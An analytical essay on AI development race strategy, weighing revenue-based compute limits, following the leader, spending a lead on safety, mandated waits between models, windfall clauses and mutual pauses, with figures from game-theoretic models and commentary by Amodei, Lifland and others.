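In Dwarkesh Podcast's *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei says he expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and he and the interviewer discuss whether Anthropic is spending too little on computing given that belief. His remark that a company can go bankrupt if revenue grows fivefold instead of tenfold gives a reason for restraint.

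Suppose a developer with $10 billion of revenue commits to $60 billion of computing for next year. If revenue grows tenfold, it has $40 billion to spare. If revenue grows fivefold, which would be exceptional for almost any other company, it is $10 billion short. A commitment of $45 billion would be affordable even with the slower growth, but if demand grew tenfold, the developer might have too few chips to serve its customers and train its next model.

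The limit has to be based on revenue the developer can count on. A limit of 60% of forecast revenue would have allowed the $60 billion commitment, but the forecast was wrong.

A revenue limit makes a developer's stake rise and fall with its winnings, as a Kelly gambler's does. It also protects the developer's solvency, which is valuable if the race has more rounds, because a solvent developer can enter the next one. But if the next round is decisive, solvency may be worth very little to the loser (second row of the table).

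Nor does the limit do much to slow the race. A fixed share of revenue that grows fivefold is spending that grows fivefold.

### Following close behind

A developer could also stay a few months behind the leaders and let them pay for the most expensive discoveries. Followers have managed this so far, partly by learning from the leaders' published ideas and models.

The strategy saves money and, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, does not directly increase the risk of disaster. But it may put more pressure on the leader. In Gan's model, labs put 11% of their computing power into research when there are two labs and 50% when there are three.

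Anthropic says one reason to be at the front is to influence safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can draw others into a "race to the top" on safety, for example because job candidates tell rivals which of its practices attracted them. He concedes that a company that is behind can still do this to some extent, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this concession as a reason not to push for the lead.

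Mowshowitz has a good point. If a company can keep much of its influence from second place, it loses less by coming second than the argument for leading implies. But Amodei also thinks a company has less influence in second place, and nobody has measured how much less.

Whether following provides half the benefit for half the money depends on the value of second place. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) represents this with a variable called the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Following is a sensible partial stake when the winner's advantage is near 0, but when it is near 1, following is worthwhile only if the follower can overtake the leader before the race ends. A follower that keeps enough chips and engineers ready to do that may not save much money.

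### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can stake time as well as money. It can use part of its lead to test and improve its systems while its rivals catch up.

In the first formal model of AI racing, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, developers make a similar choice about how much safety to give up for speed. As Roussel and colleagues recount, the model showed that competition pushes developers to skimp on safety, and that knowing more about a rival's progress can make this worse. Developers in that model choose only once, while those in newer models can respond to each other.

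Gan's contest function gives a rough estimate of how a lead affects a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance. If it gives up six months of that lead, its chance falls to 44%, which is halfway to the 33% it would have with no lead.

The gain in safety is harder to estimate. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when all three labs race at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario rather than from data. A common rule that delayed every lab by twelve months would lower that chance to 47%. The best common rule for the labs would lower it to 6% but would extend the 18 months to 69. A twelve-month delay is less than a quarter as long as the delay under that rule but brings about 40% of the benefit. If the risk at full speed is only 25%, the best common rule lowers it to about 4%.

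One lab can't achieve this alone. If a single lab cut its research as far as the common rule requires, its two rivals would cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Extra safety work also falls short of the common rule. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall to about 54%, and the labs would offset some of the benefit by racing faster.

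These numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. For example, Gan assumes that each lab picks one research share and keeps it throughout, but a real leader could slow down near the end, when most of the danger comes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leader can pause, faster progress in safety research makes pauses easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes them harder to sustain, because a firm that stops cooperating can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

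A leader also has to know how long its lead is. If it thinks it is seven months ahead and spends five of them, but is really only four months ahead, it loses the lead.

A decisive winner can make a loser's cash worthless, but a method for controlling AI remains useful if the winner adopts it. In terms of the earlier example, a developer that publishes its safety research therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe even if it loses.

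### Waiting between models

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would make every American developer hold back in stages. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding, but he rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

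Anthropic has started with smaller steps of its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

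Waiting six weeks doesn't necessarily delay AI by six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The last column gives the delay in reaching AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of white-collar work |
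|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait after every improvement | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait throughout the transition | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

By contrast, Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can make up most of the lost time. The waits are different because they keep the best model out of the research itself. Their effect is roughly proportional to their length, since the 14-day wait is about a fifth as long as the proposed one and postpones dangerous capabilities by about a fifth to a quarter as much. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

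A 60-day wait preserves the developer's chance to stop. If testers find a dangerous flaw in that time, the developer can fix it before the model helps build another. Suppose each of six successive models has a 10% chance of a catastrophic flaw, and waiting lets the developer find and fix half of these flaws. The chance of getting through all six models safely then rises from 53% to 74%, but it stays at 53% if the developer finds the flaws and carries on without fixing them.

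A developer can commit itself to one step, learn something, and then decide about the next. This is closer to a partial stake than any spending limit is. Anthropic, for example, has said that it will extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

The waits may still be too short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. By Lifland's estimates, even the proposed law would add less than six months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

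Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks that Amodei is now offering to slow to 85, but that the driver needs to stop. The comparison is fair if developers learn nothing on the way, because a slower car then only reaches the edge a little later. Amodei answers that researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from today's models. If so, slowing down has some value, but 14 days leaves little time to learn.

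A longer wait would help more but use up more of the lead. The best American models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up at least half of that. This is why Lifland thinks a long slowdown probably requires China's agreement.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

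### Sharing the prize

Rivals can also reduce what is at stake by agreeing to share the gains instead of racing, as Drexler proposed. A weaker agreement would let the race go ahead but give the loser part of the prize. Tan discusses one version, a windfall clause, under which the winner pays out some of its profits.

A small share may not help. The table again uses the developer that keeps whatever it doesn't invest. Its rival still invests 0.5, but the loser now gets part of the prize of 10.

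| Loser's share of the prize | Best investment with log utility | With linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 92% | 91% |
| 40% | 49% | 50% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Promising the loser 10% of the prize makes a developer with log utility invest more. Without the promise, it holds back 35% of its resources in case it loses. With the promise, it no longer needs a reserve, because a tenth of the prize is worth as much as everything it started with. Investment falls below the original 65% only when the loser's share is close to half.

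Tan's model also requires a large share when a disaster would cause large losses. Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and that each rival loses 100 if it is not. The loser would then have to receive 40% of the prize to remove the winner's incentive to deploy earlier than is best for both. If each rival would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the loser's share would have to be 49%. Tan favours combining a windfall clause with a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without independent safety certification.

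A mutual limit on spending could save both sides money without changing the odds. Suppose the rival also has resources of 1 and log utility, and losers keep what they don't invest. If each responds to the other, both invest about 61%, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If both invested 6%, the odds would be the same, but the loser would keep 94% of its resources instead of 39%. But neither can safely cut its investment alone, because the other would then be much more likely to win.

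The heads of two leading developers have said they would accept an arrangement of this kind. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so" (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

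*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster continues until both have stopped. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops first loses its position without getting its rival to stop in time.

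Better monitoring can also backfire at first. When firms aren't sure that their rivals are rational, somewhat faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so each may refuse to stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar view. They consider two states that can each pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of the technology. If losing control would be bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. If it would be somewhat less bad, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are close to level and the winner takes everything. An agreement that gave the loser a substantial part of the gains would weaken that temptation, provided the states believed the winner would honour it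 after winning.
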